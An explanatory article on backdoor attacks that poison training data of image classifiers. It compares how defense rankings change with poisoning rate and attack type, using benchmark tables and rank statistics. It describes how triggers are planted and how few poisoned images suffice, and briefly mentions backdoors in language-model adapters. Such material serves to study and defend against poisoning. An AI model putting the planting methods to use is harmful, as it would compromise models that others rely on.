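# How Poisoning Rate and Attack Type Change the Ranking of Backdoor Defenses

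## Backdoor attacks, the defenses against them, and how defenses are ranked

A backdoor attack plants a hidden behavior in a machine learning model during training. The model works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the model gives an answer the attacker chose. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a traffic-sign detector that was about as accurate as a clean one but misclassified most stop signs bearing a small yellow square as speed-limit signs. When they stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

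Backdoor attacks are possible because few people who use a model control everything that went into it. Training data often comes from strangers, and many users download a finished model or pay another company to train one. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on defenses against these attacks from 2018 to 2025. Anyone choosing among these defenses needs a ranking, but the order depends on the attack, particularly on how much of the data the attacker altered and what the trigger looks like.

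### One attack from start to finish

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training images per class and 10,000 test images. Suppose an attacker wants to be able to make a model classify any image she chooses as "bird". She picks 500 training images at random, stamps a 3×3-pixel black-and-white square in the corner of each, changes their labels to "bird" and puts them back. The victim then trains a classifier on the whole training set in the usual way.

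Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the labels. The 500 altered images show trucks, cats, ships and so on, and the patch is almost the only thing they have in common, so linking the patch to "bird" is the easiest way to fit them all. The network learns the same thing from the other 49,500 images as it would have without the attack. The victim sees nothing wrong when checking the model on held-out photographs, because none of them carries the patch. In tests on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found that the error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. When the attacker later puts the same patch on a picture of a truck, the model classifies it as "bird".

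In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) repeated this attack on CIFAR-10 and found that about 75 altered images were enough, far fewer than she used.

### Poisoning rates, counts and the clean-label limit

The poisoning rate is the fraction of training examples that are altered. The attack above has a rate of 1%, and Turner and colleagues' attack, with 75 images, has a rate of 0.15%. Most of the evidence on how the rate affects defenses comes from benchmarks that use a fixed set of rates. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%, which on CIFAR-10 means 50, 250, 500, 2,500 and 5,000 images. In the papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed, 1% and 5% were the most common rates.

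A poisoning rate given as a percentage can obscure how few poisoned images an effective attack needs. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added about 50 poisoned images to a face-recognition training set of around 600,000 and reached an attack success rate above 90%. Their poisoning rate was about 0.008%, less than a tenth of the lowest rate in *BackdoorBench*.

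Papers also calculate the rate in different ways, so a reader has to check the denominator before comparing two results:

- Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, define a poisoning ratio of poisoned to clean examples. With 5,000 poisoned images among 50,000, that ratio is 11.1%, where the share of the total is 10%. At 1% the two definitions almost coincide.
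- Gu and colleagues added poisoned copies to the training set and left the originals in place, so copies of 10% of the images make up about 9.1% of the enlarged set.
- Turner and colleagues give the share of a single class. Their 6% is 300 images, or 0.6% of CIFAR-10.

The last convention is natural for clean-label attacks. The attack on the bird class was a dirty-label attack because the attacker changed the labels, and anyone who looked through the altered images would find trucks labeled as birds. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels correct. This makes the poison harder to spot, but if there is only one target class, it also limits the poisoning rate to that class's share of the training set. That share is 10% on CIFAR-10 (5,000 of 50,000 images) and 1% on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images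 spread over 100 classes.

| Dataset | Training images | Images at 0.1% | Images at 1% | Images at 10% | Highest clean-label rate, one target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 50,000 | 50 | 500 | 5,000 | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 50,000 | 50 | 500 | 5,000 | 1% |
| GTSRB traffic signs (43 classes) | 39,209 | 39 | 392 | 3,921 | varies by class, 2.3% on average |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 100,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.5% |

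The limit makes fair comparisons difficult. On ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, Abad and colleagues could not match the other attacks' poisoning rates with their clean-label attack, even by poisoning an entire class.

A clean-label attack also behaves differently when it poisons every image in the target class. When Turner and colleagues poisoned all 5,000 images of a class, the model came to rely completely on the trigger and misclassified every ordinary image of that class. A clean-label attack reaches this limit on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate. The network then never sees a target-class image without the trigger during training, and the damage shows up in ordinary testing. *BackdoorBench* includes clean-label attacks at exactly this rate, so its 5% and 10% results for them should not be treated as part of a single smooth trend.

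### The attacks that benchmarks use

Ten attacks recur in the comparisons. Four are dirty-label attacks in which the attacker only touches the data:

- **BadNets** is the attack described above, with a small fixed patch.
- **Blended**, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a faint second picture, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon, into the whole image.
- **SSBA** adds a barely visible pattern that differs from image to image.
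- **Adaptive-Blend** is a version of Blended designed so that poisoned images do not stand apart from clean ones in the network's internal representation.

Three are clean-label attacks. The obvious way to build one, stamping the BadNets patch on correctly labeled images, mostly fails. Turner and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10, and even with a quarter of the target class poisoned the attack passed 50% success for only one of the ten classes. The network can already recognize a bird as a bird, so it has little reason to learn the patch. Each of the three deals with this in its own way:

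- **Label-Consistent (LC)**, from Turner and colleagues, first distorts the target-class images slightly so that they are hard to recognize, which pushes the network to rely on the patch. With 75 such images the attack passed 50% success for half of the classes.
- **SIG** lays a faint wave of light and dark stripes over target-class images. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, introduced it and made up for the weaker learning signal with more poison. In their tests on handwritten digits, which used a faint brightness ramp in place of the stripes, success fell off quickly once they poisoned less than 20% of the target class, or about 2% of the dataset.
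- **Narcissus** uses a pattern that the attacker has optimized to resemble the target class in the eyes of a classifier. *Narcissus* (2022) reports success comparable to dirty-label BadNets and Blended on CIFAR-10 with just 25 poisoned images, a rate of 0.05%.

In the remaining three, the attacker runs the training as well as supplying the data. Dunnett and colleagues call this outsourced training.

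- **WaNet** bends the image slightly, as if it were printed on rubber.
- **Input-Aware** generates a separate patch-like trigger for every image, and the trigger made for one image does not work on another.
- **BPP** reduces the number of colors in the image.

### Four families of defense

**Sample separation** works on the training set. The defender looks for a measurement on which poisoned and clean examples differ, sorts the examples by it, and discards the suspects or makes the model unlearn them. In activation clustering (AC), for example, the defender checks whether the network's activations for the images of a class form two clusters and treats the smaller one as poison. Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) relies on the observation that networks tend to fit poisoned examples sooner than clean ones. Sample separation requires the defender to have the poisoned dataset and be able to train on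 it, but some methods, including ABL, need no clean data.

In **fine-tuning**, the defender trains a finished model a little further on examples known to be clean, hoping to move its weights away from the backdoor. Plain fine-tuning (FT) does only this, while neural attention distillation (NAD) adds a second copy of the model as a teacher. Wu and colleagues allowed the defender 5% of the training set as clean data, which is 2,500 images on CIFAR-10.

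**Pruning** is based on the idea that a small group of neurons carries the backdoor, and that switching them off disables it. The methods differ in how they pick the neurons. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) perturbs the neurons' weights and removes the neurons that react most strongly. Most pruning methods require the model and a small set of clean data, but channel Lipschitzness pruning (CLP) needs only the model's weights.

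To **unlearn a reconstructed trigger**, Neural Cleanse (NC) first searches for a small change that would make the model assign images of every other class to one target class, because a backdoor provides such a shortcut. The defender then adds the recovered pattern to clean images, keeps their correct labels and trains the model to ignore the pattern. I-BAU works similarly but uses adversarial perturbations, which are small changes computed to make the model err. These methods also need the model and some clean images.

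The last three families are forms of purification, which removes a backdoor from a model that already has one. Someone who downloads a checkpoint (a file of trained weights) from a public repository can usually gather a few clean images but almost never has the publisher's training data, so they can use purification but not sample separation. A company that collects its own data from untrusted sources can use all four families, provided it can find clean examples for the methods that need them. A customer who can only send queries to someone else's model can use none of them.

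Benchmarks do not always stay within these boundaries. The first edition of *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested every pairing of eight attacks and nine defenses, including WaNet with ABL. In WaNet, the attacker trains the model and has no reason to hand over the poisoned data that ABL requires. Results from such a pairing can still help explain how the methods work, but they should count for little in a ranking meant for people who download models.

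### Measuring a defense

Three numbers describe a model before and after a defense.

**Attack success rate (ASR)** is the share of triggered test images, from classes other than the target, that the model assigns to the target class. If f is the model, T the operation that adds the trigger, y the true class and t the target, then

ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ].

Without the condition y ≠ t, even a model with no backdoor would have a success rate of about 9%, because a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set shows birds and the model would classify most of them as birds.

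**Clean accuracy** is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. It has to be reported with ASR because a defender can always defeat a backdoor by ruining the model. Abad and colleagues found that on CIFAR-100, at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, a purification method called AIBD reduced the average ASR to zero but left clean accuracy at 3.5%.

**Robust accuracy** is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their true class. A model that stops classifying a triggered truck as a bird may still classify it as a ship, which lowers ASR even though the answer is still wrong. ASR and robust accuracy can therefore add up to less than 100%, and the gap is the share of triggered images assigned to some other wrong class. Wu and colleagues found that this gap was smallest on CIFAR-10 and grew with the number of classes.

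One defense may remove more of the backdoor while another preserves more clean accuracy, so the order of defenses can depend on the measure. To get a single ranking, some researchers sort by attack success rate (ASR) alone, while others combine the drop in ASR and the loss of clean accuracy into one score, the defense effectiveness rating (DER).

### Every ranking has a condition behind it

Any score is computed on a model poisoned under a particular condition, which is the combination of attack, poisoning rate, dataset and network architecture. The full design of the 2024 edition of *BackdoorBench* had twelve attacks, five rates, four datasets and four architectures, which makes 960 possible conditions, each with its own ranking of the sixteen defenses. Its overview charts show one architecture at a poisoning rate of 5%.

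A defender knows the model's task and can usually tell its architecture from the model file, but typically doesn't know the attack or the poisoning rate. *ODPure* (2026), a paper on protecting object detectors, uses a typical threat model in which the defender has no prior knowledge of the trigger's pattern, size or location, or of whether there is a trigger at all. A company that collects its own data may have an upper bound on the poisoning rate, since outside contributors who supplied 2% of the examples cannot have poisoned more than 2%. Someone who downloads a checkpoint has no such bound.

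Defenders have to choose a defense before they know the poisoning rate or attack type, so they cannot look up the ranking for their own situation and take the winner. A first-place ranking against BadNets at a 5% poisoning rate is useful to them only to the extent that it holds at other rates and against other triggers.

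## A rank reversal worked through, and how to tell it from chance

A defense can drop from first place to last when the attacker poisons half as many images. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, ran seven purification methods on backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers with the ResNet-18 architecture. The defender had 2% of the training data as clean images. Two of the methods are ANP and I-BAU. The other five are forms of fine-tuning:

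- **FT+SAM** and **NGF** fine-tune the model with special optimizers.
- **FE-tuning** gives the last layer new random weights, freezes it and retrains the rest.
- **FT-init** also resets the last layer, but then retrains everything.
- **FST** works like FT-init, with a penalty that pushes the last layer away from its old weights.

The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, after each defense for the clean-label attack LC and the dirty-label attack Blended. Lower is better.

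| Defense | LC, 1% | LC, 0.5% | Blended, 1% | Blended, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.16 | 100 | 98.12 | 92.46 |
| ANP | 4.18 | 98.17 | 1.18 | 7.92 |
| I-BAU | 10.33 | 81.94 | 24.57 | 15.73 |
| FT+SAM | 27.88 | 84.37 | 14.59 | 29.32 |
| NGF | 59.08 | 51.96 | 10.73 | 10.03 |
| FE-tuning | 64.97 | 22.66 | 8.50 | 6.48 |
| FT-init | 89.86 | 96.16 | 61.23 | 49.80 |
| FST | 0.30 | 1.71 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

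FST, the method that Min and colleagues propose, came first in all four columns. The comparison below covers the other six methods, including FE-tuning and FT-init, which Min and colleagues also developed as early steps toward FST. When the poisoning rate for LC dropped from 1% to 0.5%, ANP fell from first of the six to last and left the backdoor almost intact, while FE-tuning rose from fifth to first.

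### Counting the swaps

Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, measures how well two rankings agree. It looks at every pair of defenses and checks whether the two keep their order when the condition changes. With n defenses there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If C pairs keep their order and D pairs swap, then

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Two identical rankings give 1, and a complete reversal gives −1. A value of 0 means that as many pairs swapped as stayed.

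Six defenses make 15 pairs. Against LC, ANP beats the other five at 1% poisoning and loses to all of them at 0.5%, which swaps five pairs. NGF and FE-tuning each overtake both I-BAU and FT+SAM, which swaps four more, and FE-tuning overtakes NGF, which brings the total to ten. The other five pairs keep their order, so τ = (5 − 10)/15 = −0.33.

Against Blended, only two pairs swap: FE-tuning overtakes ANP, and I-BAU overtakes FT+SAM. The other 13 keep their order, so τ = (13 − 2)/15 = 0.73. The defenses, dataset, architecture and change in rate are the same in both comparisons, so how much the rate affects the ranking depends on the attack. It also depends on which rates are compared. For LC, the same calculation between 5% and 1% gives 0.60, so most pairs kept their order through that fivefold cut, and the ranking broke down only at the next step.

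τ depends on which defenses are compared. Adding FST, which never changes places with another defense, raises τ from −0.33 to 0.05 for LC and from 0.73 to 0.81 for Blended. A benchmark with one clear winner can therefore look fairly stable even if every defense below first place has changed rank.

Kendall's τ also doesn't account for the size of the gaps. ANP ranks last at 0.5%, but it is only two points behind FT-init, and a defender would regard both as failures. Six other swaps are much harder to dismiss. ANP, I-BAU and FT+SAM each beat both NGF and FE-tuning at 1% and lost to both at 0.5%, by about 30 points or more each time. The gaps in the two Blended swaps were at most 14 points.

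### Could the swap be chance?

Min and colleagues' table gives one number per cell. The standard deviations at the bottom measure the spread across attacks and poisoning rates, not across repeated runs. A second run would give different numbers because it would start from different random weights, process the images in a different order and perhaps poison different images.

The test images add little noise. CIFAR-10 has about 9,000 test images outside the target class, so sampling error on any ASR in the table is at most about one percentage point either way. Noise large enough to reorder the defenses would have to come from training the model or applying the defense.

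Abad and colleagues measured this noise by repeating one experiment ten times, using BadNets at a 0.5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18. Clean accuracy was stable for most defenses, but ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half of them. The attack and dataset were different, so the size of the fluctuations doesn't carry over directly to LC on CIFAR-10. But the poisoning rate and architecture are the same as in the second LC column, and a single run at that rate is weak evidence about a defense's ASR.

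Results can vary less between runs at higher poisoning rates. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) tested eight defenses against BadNets on CIFAR-10 at a 10% rate, eleven times each. Seven reduced ASR to 5% or less in every run. Neural Cleanse did so in eight of the eleven, so a single test could have shown either success or failure.

An attack's strength can vary between training runs. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) reports on CIFAR-10 models trained with five random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) at a 5% poisoning rate. Before any defense, WaNet's ASR ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%, while the ASR for BadNets and Blended varied by less than half a point. A defense tested on a WaNet model with a weak backdoor will look better than it is. This variation can't explain the LC reversal, because the undefended LC models had an ASR above 99% at both rates.

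I-BAU's results on LC do suggest noise. As the poisoning rate falls from 5% to 1% to 0.5%, its remaining ASR drops from 42% to 10% and then rises to 82%. This zigzag may have a real cause, but large differences between runs would also produce one.

In a neighboring field, an apparent reversal disappeared when the experiment was repeated. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares methods for making a published model hard to retrain for harmful purposes. With a single seed, RepNoise beat its rival BECON in two of the attack settings. In one of these, 20 epochs (passes through the data) of harmful retraining, RepNoise had a harmfulness score of 15.7 against BECON's 27.5, where lower is better. Two more seeds gave RepNoise 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON stayed near 24.6. Averaged over the three seeds, BECON was ahead in this setting and about level with RepNoise in the other.

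The same uncertainty affects claims about poisoning thresholds. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes attacks on small add-on modules for language models. In a first sweep with one seed, ASR jumped from 1.7% with 10 poisoned examples to 100% with 25. According to the paper, a single-seed sweep can't distinguish a sharp threshold from a gradual rise with large differences between seeds. A finer sweep with several seeds followed.

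### What τ can show without repeated runs

Suppose the true order of the defenses is the same at both rates, and a single run orders a given pair correctly with probability p. Two independent runs agree about that pair with probability p² + (1 − p)² and disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The difference between these probabilities is (2p − 1)², and the expected τ is the average of this difference over all pairs, so it is below 1 whenever there is noise. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for data tables that contain text, derives the expected τ between two independent benchmarks. This expected τ rises with the gaps between methods and falls with the noise.

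If p were 0.93 for every pair, the expected τ between two runs at the same poisoning rate would be 0.74. The Blended result of 0.73 is close to that, so it is no evidence that the rate changed the ranking.

The LC result is harder to attribute to noise. If the true order had stayed the same, the expected τ would be (2p − 1)², which is never negative, so a τ of −0.33 would take bad luck as well as heavy noise. But with only six defenses, that much bad luck is not rare. If noise swamped every real difference, so that all 720 possible orders were equally likely, ten or more of the 15 pairs would swap 23% of the time. The 30-point gaps are stronger evidence of a real reversal, though how strong depends on how much each defense varies from run to run.

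A direct way to check whether a rank reversal is due to chance is to compare τ between poisoning rates with τ between repeated runs at one rate. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* applies this idea to measures of how visible an attack is inside the network. On some measures, the order of the attacks changed between seeds, mainly because the attacks had close values.

### What it takes to call a reversal real

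For each repetition, the tester has to poison the data again, train a new model and apply every defense to a copy of it. Xu and colleagues count each full rerun as one repetition. Running a defense ten times on one backdoored model would measure only the randomness of the defense.

Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, separate factors to average over, such as seeds, from the settings specified in a result. The poisoning rate is one of those settings, so the tester compares the defenses at each rate separately. Li and Ni count a reversal only if the confidence interval for the gap between two competitors excludes zero in both settings and the gap has opposite signs. If either interval includes zero, they name no winner and don't treat that as evidence of a tie.

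They applied this rule to 270 pairs of language models, each tested with no worked examples in the prompt and then with two. In 221 pairs the same model won both times, 16 pairs reversed, and 33 remained undecided. The rule is cautious, and in simulations it detected only 68% of the planted reversals.

Ranks can have confidence intervals too. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, build them from pairwise tests. A defense's best rank is one plus the number of defenses significantly better than it, and its worst rank is the total number of defenses minus the number significantly worse. If one of the six defenses is significantly better than NGF and two are significantly worse, NGF's interval is 2 to 4. A reversal for ANP would be convincing if its interval were near the top at 1% poisoning and near the bottom at 0.5%, with no overlap between the two.

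A popular shortcut is the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the existing results and recomputes the ranking each time. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time when some methods were tied, compared with 98% for intervals built from tests. Near-ties are common among backdoor defenses. Against WaNet at a 0.5% poisoning rate, all seven defenses tested by Min and colleagues left an ASR between 0.4% and 1.3%, and a ranking based on such small differences means little. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) suggest setting a margin in advance and testing whether a gap exceeds it.

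Testing many pairs can produce false findings unless the tester corrects for the number of tests. With 15 independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one false finding is 54%. Holm's method, which Neuhof and Benjamini use, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

This gives a rough idea of how many runs are needed. If two defenses were equally good, the chance that the same one would win all ten runs is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 0.20%. That is below the strictest Holm threshold for 15 pairs, 0.33%, but the chance for nine wins out of nine, 0.39%, is above it. Testing all pairs at both rates involves 30 comparisons and requires eleven runs at each rate. A researcher who names one pair in advance needs only six. Tests that use the size of the gaps can require fewer runs, but they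 usually assume that results follow a bell curve, which is a poor assumption for a defense that either removes a backdoor or leaves it almost untouched.

Testers who check results as they come in and stop once the ranking looks clear are more likely to mistake chance for a real difference. Stopping early can save a lot of computing time, since Abad and colleagues' benchmark took more than 170 days. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated repeated checking with six equally good models and 200 looks at the data. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of simulations. Testers can avoid the problem by fixing the number of runs beforehand or by using intervals designed for repeated checking, which Khosravi and Huo provide.

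Xu and colleagues corrected the training schedule that *BackdoorBench* uses for WaNet and compared how eight backdoor defenses ranked by defense effectiveness rating (DER) before and after the change. Three of the 28 pairs swapped order, which gives a τ of 0.79. However, they could not reliably separate the two defenses in any of these three pairs across repeated runs on the original WaNet models.

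A reversal can pass every test and still have a different cause from the one it is attributed to. Fifteen of Li and Ni's 16 reversals involved the same model, Llama-3.2-3B. With two examples in the prompt, its accuracy on one benchmark was 67% when the examples came directly before the question and 89% when they were presented as earlier chat turns. The formatting had caused the drop more than the number of examples had.

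Part of ANP's jump from 4% to 98% ASR against LC may similarly come from the choice of pruning threshold. Min and colleagues tried a range of thresholds and reported results that combined low ASR with acceptable clean accuracy. ANP's clean accuracy was 88.0% at the 1% poisoning rate and 92.5% at 0.5%, which suggests that it pruned more heavily at 1%. Repeating both conditions over the same fixed set of thresholds would show how much of the jump is due to the poisoning rate.

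## What three large benchmarks found when they varied rate and attack

Three groups have tested defenses in thousands of experiments while varying both the poisoning rate and the attack, and they disagree about the effect of the rate. Wu and colleagues concluded that more poison can make an attack easier to defend against. Dunnett and colleagues found that the rate made little difference to most defenses. Abad and colleagues concluded that defenses become less robust as the rate rises. Their results conflict less than their conclusions, because much of the difference comes from which conditions each group tested and how it averaged the results.

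### How the researchers designed the benchmarks

| | Wu and colleagues | Dunnett and colleagues | Abad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rates | 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5, 10% | 1, 5, 10% | 0.5, 1, 5, 20% |
| Attacks | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| Defenses | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Datasets | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB, Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-10, GTSRB, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K |
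| Architectures | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Size | 11,492 attack-defense pairs | 122,236 experiments | over 3,000 experiments |

The first column describes the 2024 edition of *BackdoorBench*. The first edition had 8,000 pairs, and the August 2025 journal version by Wu and colleagues has the same total as the 2024 edition. That total is about three quarters of the 15,360 pairs in the full design. Some gaps are unavoidable because a clean-label attack with one target class can't reach a rate of 5% on CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet.

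Dunnett and colleagues tested only purification methods. They gave the defender 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class and repeated each test ten times with a different random draw of clean images, which is why they ran so many tests. The repeats show how much a defense depends on which clean images it gets, not how much results vary when the model is retrained. Dunnett and colleagues built their experiments on the *BackdoorBench* software, so differences in code are unlikely to be the main reason they disagree with Wu and colleagues.

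Abad and colleagues tested a wider range of defenses. Some clean the training data or change how the model trains, some purify a finished model, and others try to recognize triggered inputs once the model is in use. They used the attacks BadNets, Blended, WaNet, Narcissus and AdvDoor, whose trigger is an adversarial perturbation that works on many images. They also ran the defenses on unpoisoned models.

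All three groups left each defense's settings unchanged when they changed the rate. Wu, Chen and colleagues used the values that a defense's inventors recommended. If there were none, they searched for values that reproduced the published results and kept them at every other rate (*Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"*, 2022). A defense can therefore do badly at a new rate because its settings no longer fit. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that default settings probably made several defenses look worse than they could be. But a real defender would also struggle to find better settings. As Dunnett and colleagues point out, someone who doesn't have the trigger can't measure the attack success rate (ASR), and so can only tune a defense to protect clean accuracy.

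### Which defenses did best overall

Dunnett and colleagues compared newer methods with two simple ones from 2018, plain fine-tuning (FT) and fine-pruning (FP). FP removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images, then fine-tunes what is left. They measured each method's median ASR, clean accuracy and recovery of the correct class on triggered images.

Only two newer methods, FT-SAM and SAU, were clearly better than the old ones at removing backdoors. FT-SAM is a fine-tuning method similar to the FT+SAM that Min and colleagues tested, and SAU trains the model to resist adversarial perturbations that behave like triggers. Both had a lower median ASR than FT and varied less between settings, though they lost somewhat more clean accuracy. None of the newer pruning methods beat FP on all three measures. Two of them, AWN and RNP, were meant to improve on adversarial neuron pruning (ANP),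 but ANP consistently did better than either.

In Abad and colleagues' experiments, NAD and PDB gave the best combinations of low ASR and high clean accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-100. PDB plants a harmless backdoor during training to override the attacker's. On ImageNet-1K, the only method that worked was Metasift, which picks out a clean subset of the training data. Dunnett and colleagues did not include PDB or Metasift in their comparison, because both work on the training data.

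The benchmarks sometimes disagree about the same defense. Abad and colleagues found NAD among the best, but Dunnett and colleagues found it only about as good as plain fine-tuning. In Wu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, I-BAU held up well at all five poisoning rates against all but a few attacks, whereas Dunnett and colleagues found it worse than plain fine-tuning on all three measures. The amount of clean data may partly explain the disagreement. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues gave the defender 2,500 clean images, while Dunnett and colleagues gave between 20 and 1,000.

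### Three conclusions about the poisoning rate

Wu and colleagues based their conclusion about the rate on CIFAR-10 and a single architecture, PreAct-ResNet18. For each pairing of attack and defense, they plotted the remaining ASR against the poisoning rate. ASR mostly rose with the rate when there was no defense and under defenses that filter the training data. Under FT, FP, NAD and Neural Cleanse (NC), however, many curves rose at first and then dropped sharply. Their general explanation is that a higher rate makes poisoned and clean examples easier to tell apart, which a defense can exploit.

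Wu and colleagues repeated these experiments with five random seeds, and the curves had nearly the same shapes. The main exceptions were anti-backdoor learning (ABL) at low poisoning rates and NC at all rates, where results differed greatly between seeds.

The examples that Wu and colleagues examine most closely all compare 5% with 10% poisoning for the clean-label attacks LC and SIG. At 10%, these attacks poison the whole target class, which a dirty-label attack at the same rate would not do. Some of the sharp drops at 10% may therefore come from poisoning the whole class. This is an inference, since Wu and colleagues do not separate that effect from the effect of the higher rate.

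Dunnett and colleagues note that their finding on the poisoning rate differs from that of *BackdoorBench*. They found that results varied less between rates of 1%, 5% and 10% than between attacks, datasets, architectures or amounts of clean data. The exception was FT-SAM, whose ASR results changed considerably at lower rates.

Abad and colleagues averaged ASR and clean accuracy over attacks and architectures at each poisoning rate and concluded that robustness declines nonlinearly as the rate rises.

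These conclusions do not directly contradict each other, because Wu and colleagues describe what can happen with a particular attack and defense, while the other two groups describe typical results over many conditions. A defense could do better at 10% than at 1% against LC and worse against Blended, and still have the same median at both rates.

### The CIFAR-100 averages

Abad and colleagues' averages for CIFAR-100 are the most detailed published evidence for a decline. The table shows the ASR, in percent, after eleven of their defenses, along with clean accuracy at the lowest and highest poisoning rates. Undefended models trained without poison had about 80% clean accuracy.

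| Defense | ASR, 0.5% | ASR, 1% | ASR, 5% | ASR, 20% | Clean accuracy, 0.5% | Clean accuracy, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIBD | 0.0 | 0.1 | 17.4 | 23.1 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Metasift | 8.3 | 22.7 | 47.5 | 68.3 | 12.6 | 9.1 |
| I-BAU | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.9 | 26.2 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Trap and Replace | 26.7 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 17.5 | 55.2 | 48.4 |
| CBD | 30.4 | 46.0 | 13.2 | 37.8 | 48.0 | 40.6 |
| NAD | 32.0 | 33.2 | 20.5 | 25.0 | 65.1 | 62.1 |
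| PDB | 34.3 | 36.7 | 22.0 | 20.7 | 64.6 | 60.5 |
| Spectral Signatures | 41.4 | 63.5 | 79.6 | 95.3 | 53.6 | 46.5 |
| Scale-Up | 48.6 | 62.4 | 78.0 | 84.3 | 62.2 | 55.5 |
| Incompatibility clustering | 55.9 | 65.7 | 80.0 | 95.1 | 69.2 | 63.9 |
| BadExpert | 66.8 | 73.9 | 87.9 | 98.7 | 81.0 | 80.1 |

The same four defenses take the last four places at every rate, though Spectral Signatures falls behind Scale-Up at 1% and behind incompatibility clustering at 20%. All other changes in order are among the first seven. Of the 55 pairs of defenses, five swap order between 0.5% and 1%, eleven between 1% and 5%, and nine between 5% and 20%. CBD, a method that changes how the model trains, is in 13 of these 25 swaps. Its average jumps up and down as the rate rises, which looks more like noise than an effect of the rate.

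AIBD and Metasift rank first and second at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, but both leave a model that is almost useless on ordinary images. Even on unpoisoned models, clean accuracy was only 3.6% after AIBD, 12.6% after Metasift and 39.6% after I-BAU. ABL's clean accuracy, by contrast, depends on the poisoning rate, falling from 79.9% with no poison to 17.9% at 20%.

### A swap that coincides with a missing attack

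The order of I-BAU and PDB in this table reverses between poisoning rates of 0.5% and 20%. At 0.5%, I-BAU leaves an average ASR of 24.6% and PDB leaves 34.3%. At 20%, I-BAU leaves 26.2% and PDB leaves 20.7%. On these averages alone, PDB looks like the better choice at high poisoning rates and I-BAU at low ones.

But the averages do not cover the same attacks at every rate. Narcissus is a clean-label attack, so its poisoning rate on CIFAR-100 can't exceed 1%. Abad and colleagues therefore tested it at three rates, including 0%, and the other attacks at five. The averages must then include five attacks at 0.5% and 1% but only four at 5% and 20%.

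Suppose a defense leaves an ASR of n against Narcissus and an average of a against the other four attacks. The average over all five is (4a + n)/5, and when Narcissus drops out it becomes a. The average then changes by

a − (4a + n)/5 = (a − n)/5,

even if the defense works exactly as well as before. A defense that does poorly against Narcissus seems to improve at higher rates, and one that does well against it seems to get worse.

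Abad and colleagues report that PDB and NAD nearly eliminate simpler triggers but are weak against Narcissus. Without any defense, Narcissus had an average ASR of about 69% on CIFAR-100. If PDB did not reduce this at all, removing Narcissus would lower PDB's average by (69 − 22)/5, or about 9 points. The actual drop between 1% and 5% was 14.7 points. By the same calculation, removing Narcissus would account for about 10 points of NAD's 12.7-point drop. For CBD, it could account for at most 17 of the 33 points, even if Narcissus had succeeded every time. These estimates assume that each attack has equal weight and that no runs are missing from the averages.

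I-BAU leads PDB at the two rates tested with all five attacks, and PDB leads at the two rates tested without Narcissus. This doesn't prove that dropping Narcissus caused the whole swap. At 1%, PDB would already have been ahead on the other four attacks only if it left Narcissus at least 60 points more successful than I-BAU did. That is possible, but the averages can't confirm it. Recalculating them with only the four attacks that ran at every rate would settle the question.

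The gap is also small compared with the likely noise. At a 20% poisoning rate, PDB leads I-BAU by only 5.5 points. Each average covers 16 models (four attacks on four architectures), so one model going from 0% to 100% ASR moves it by 6.25 points. The two defenses differ much more clearly in clean accuracy, which stays above 60% for PDB at every rate and is about 39% for I-BAU, so most defenders who can control training would prefer PDB regardless of the rate.

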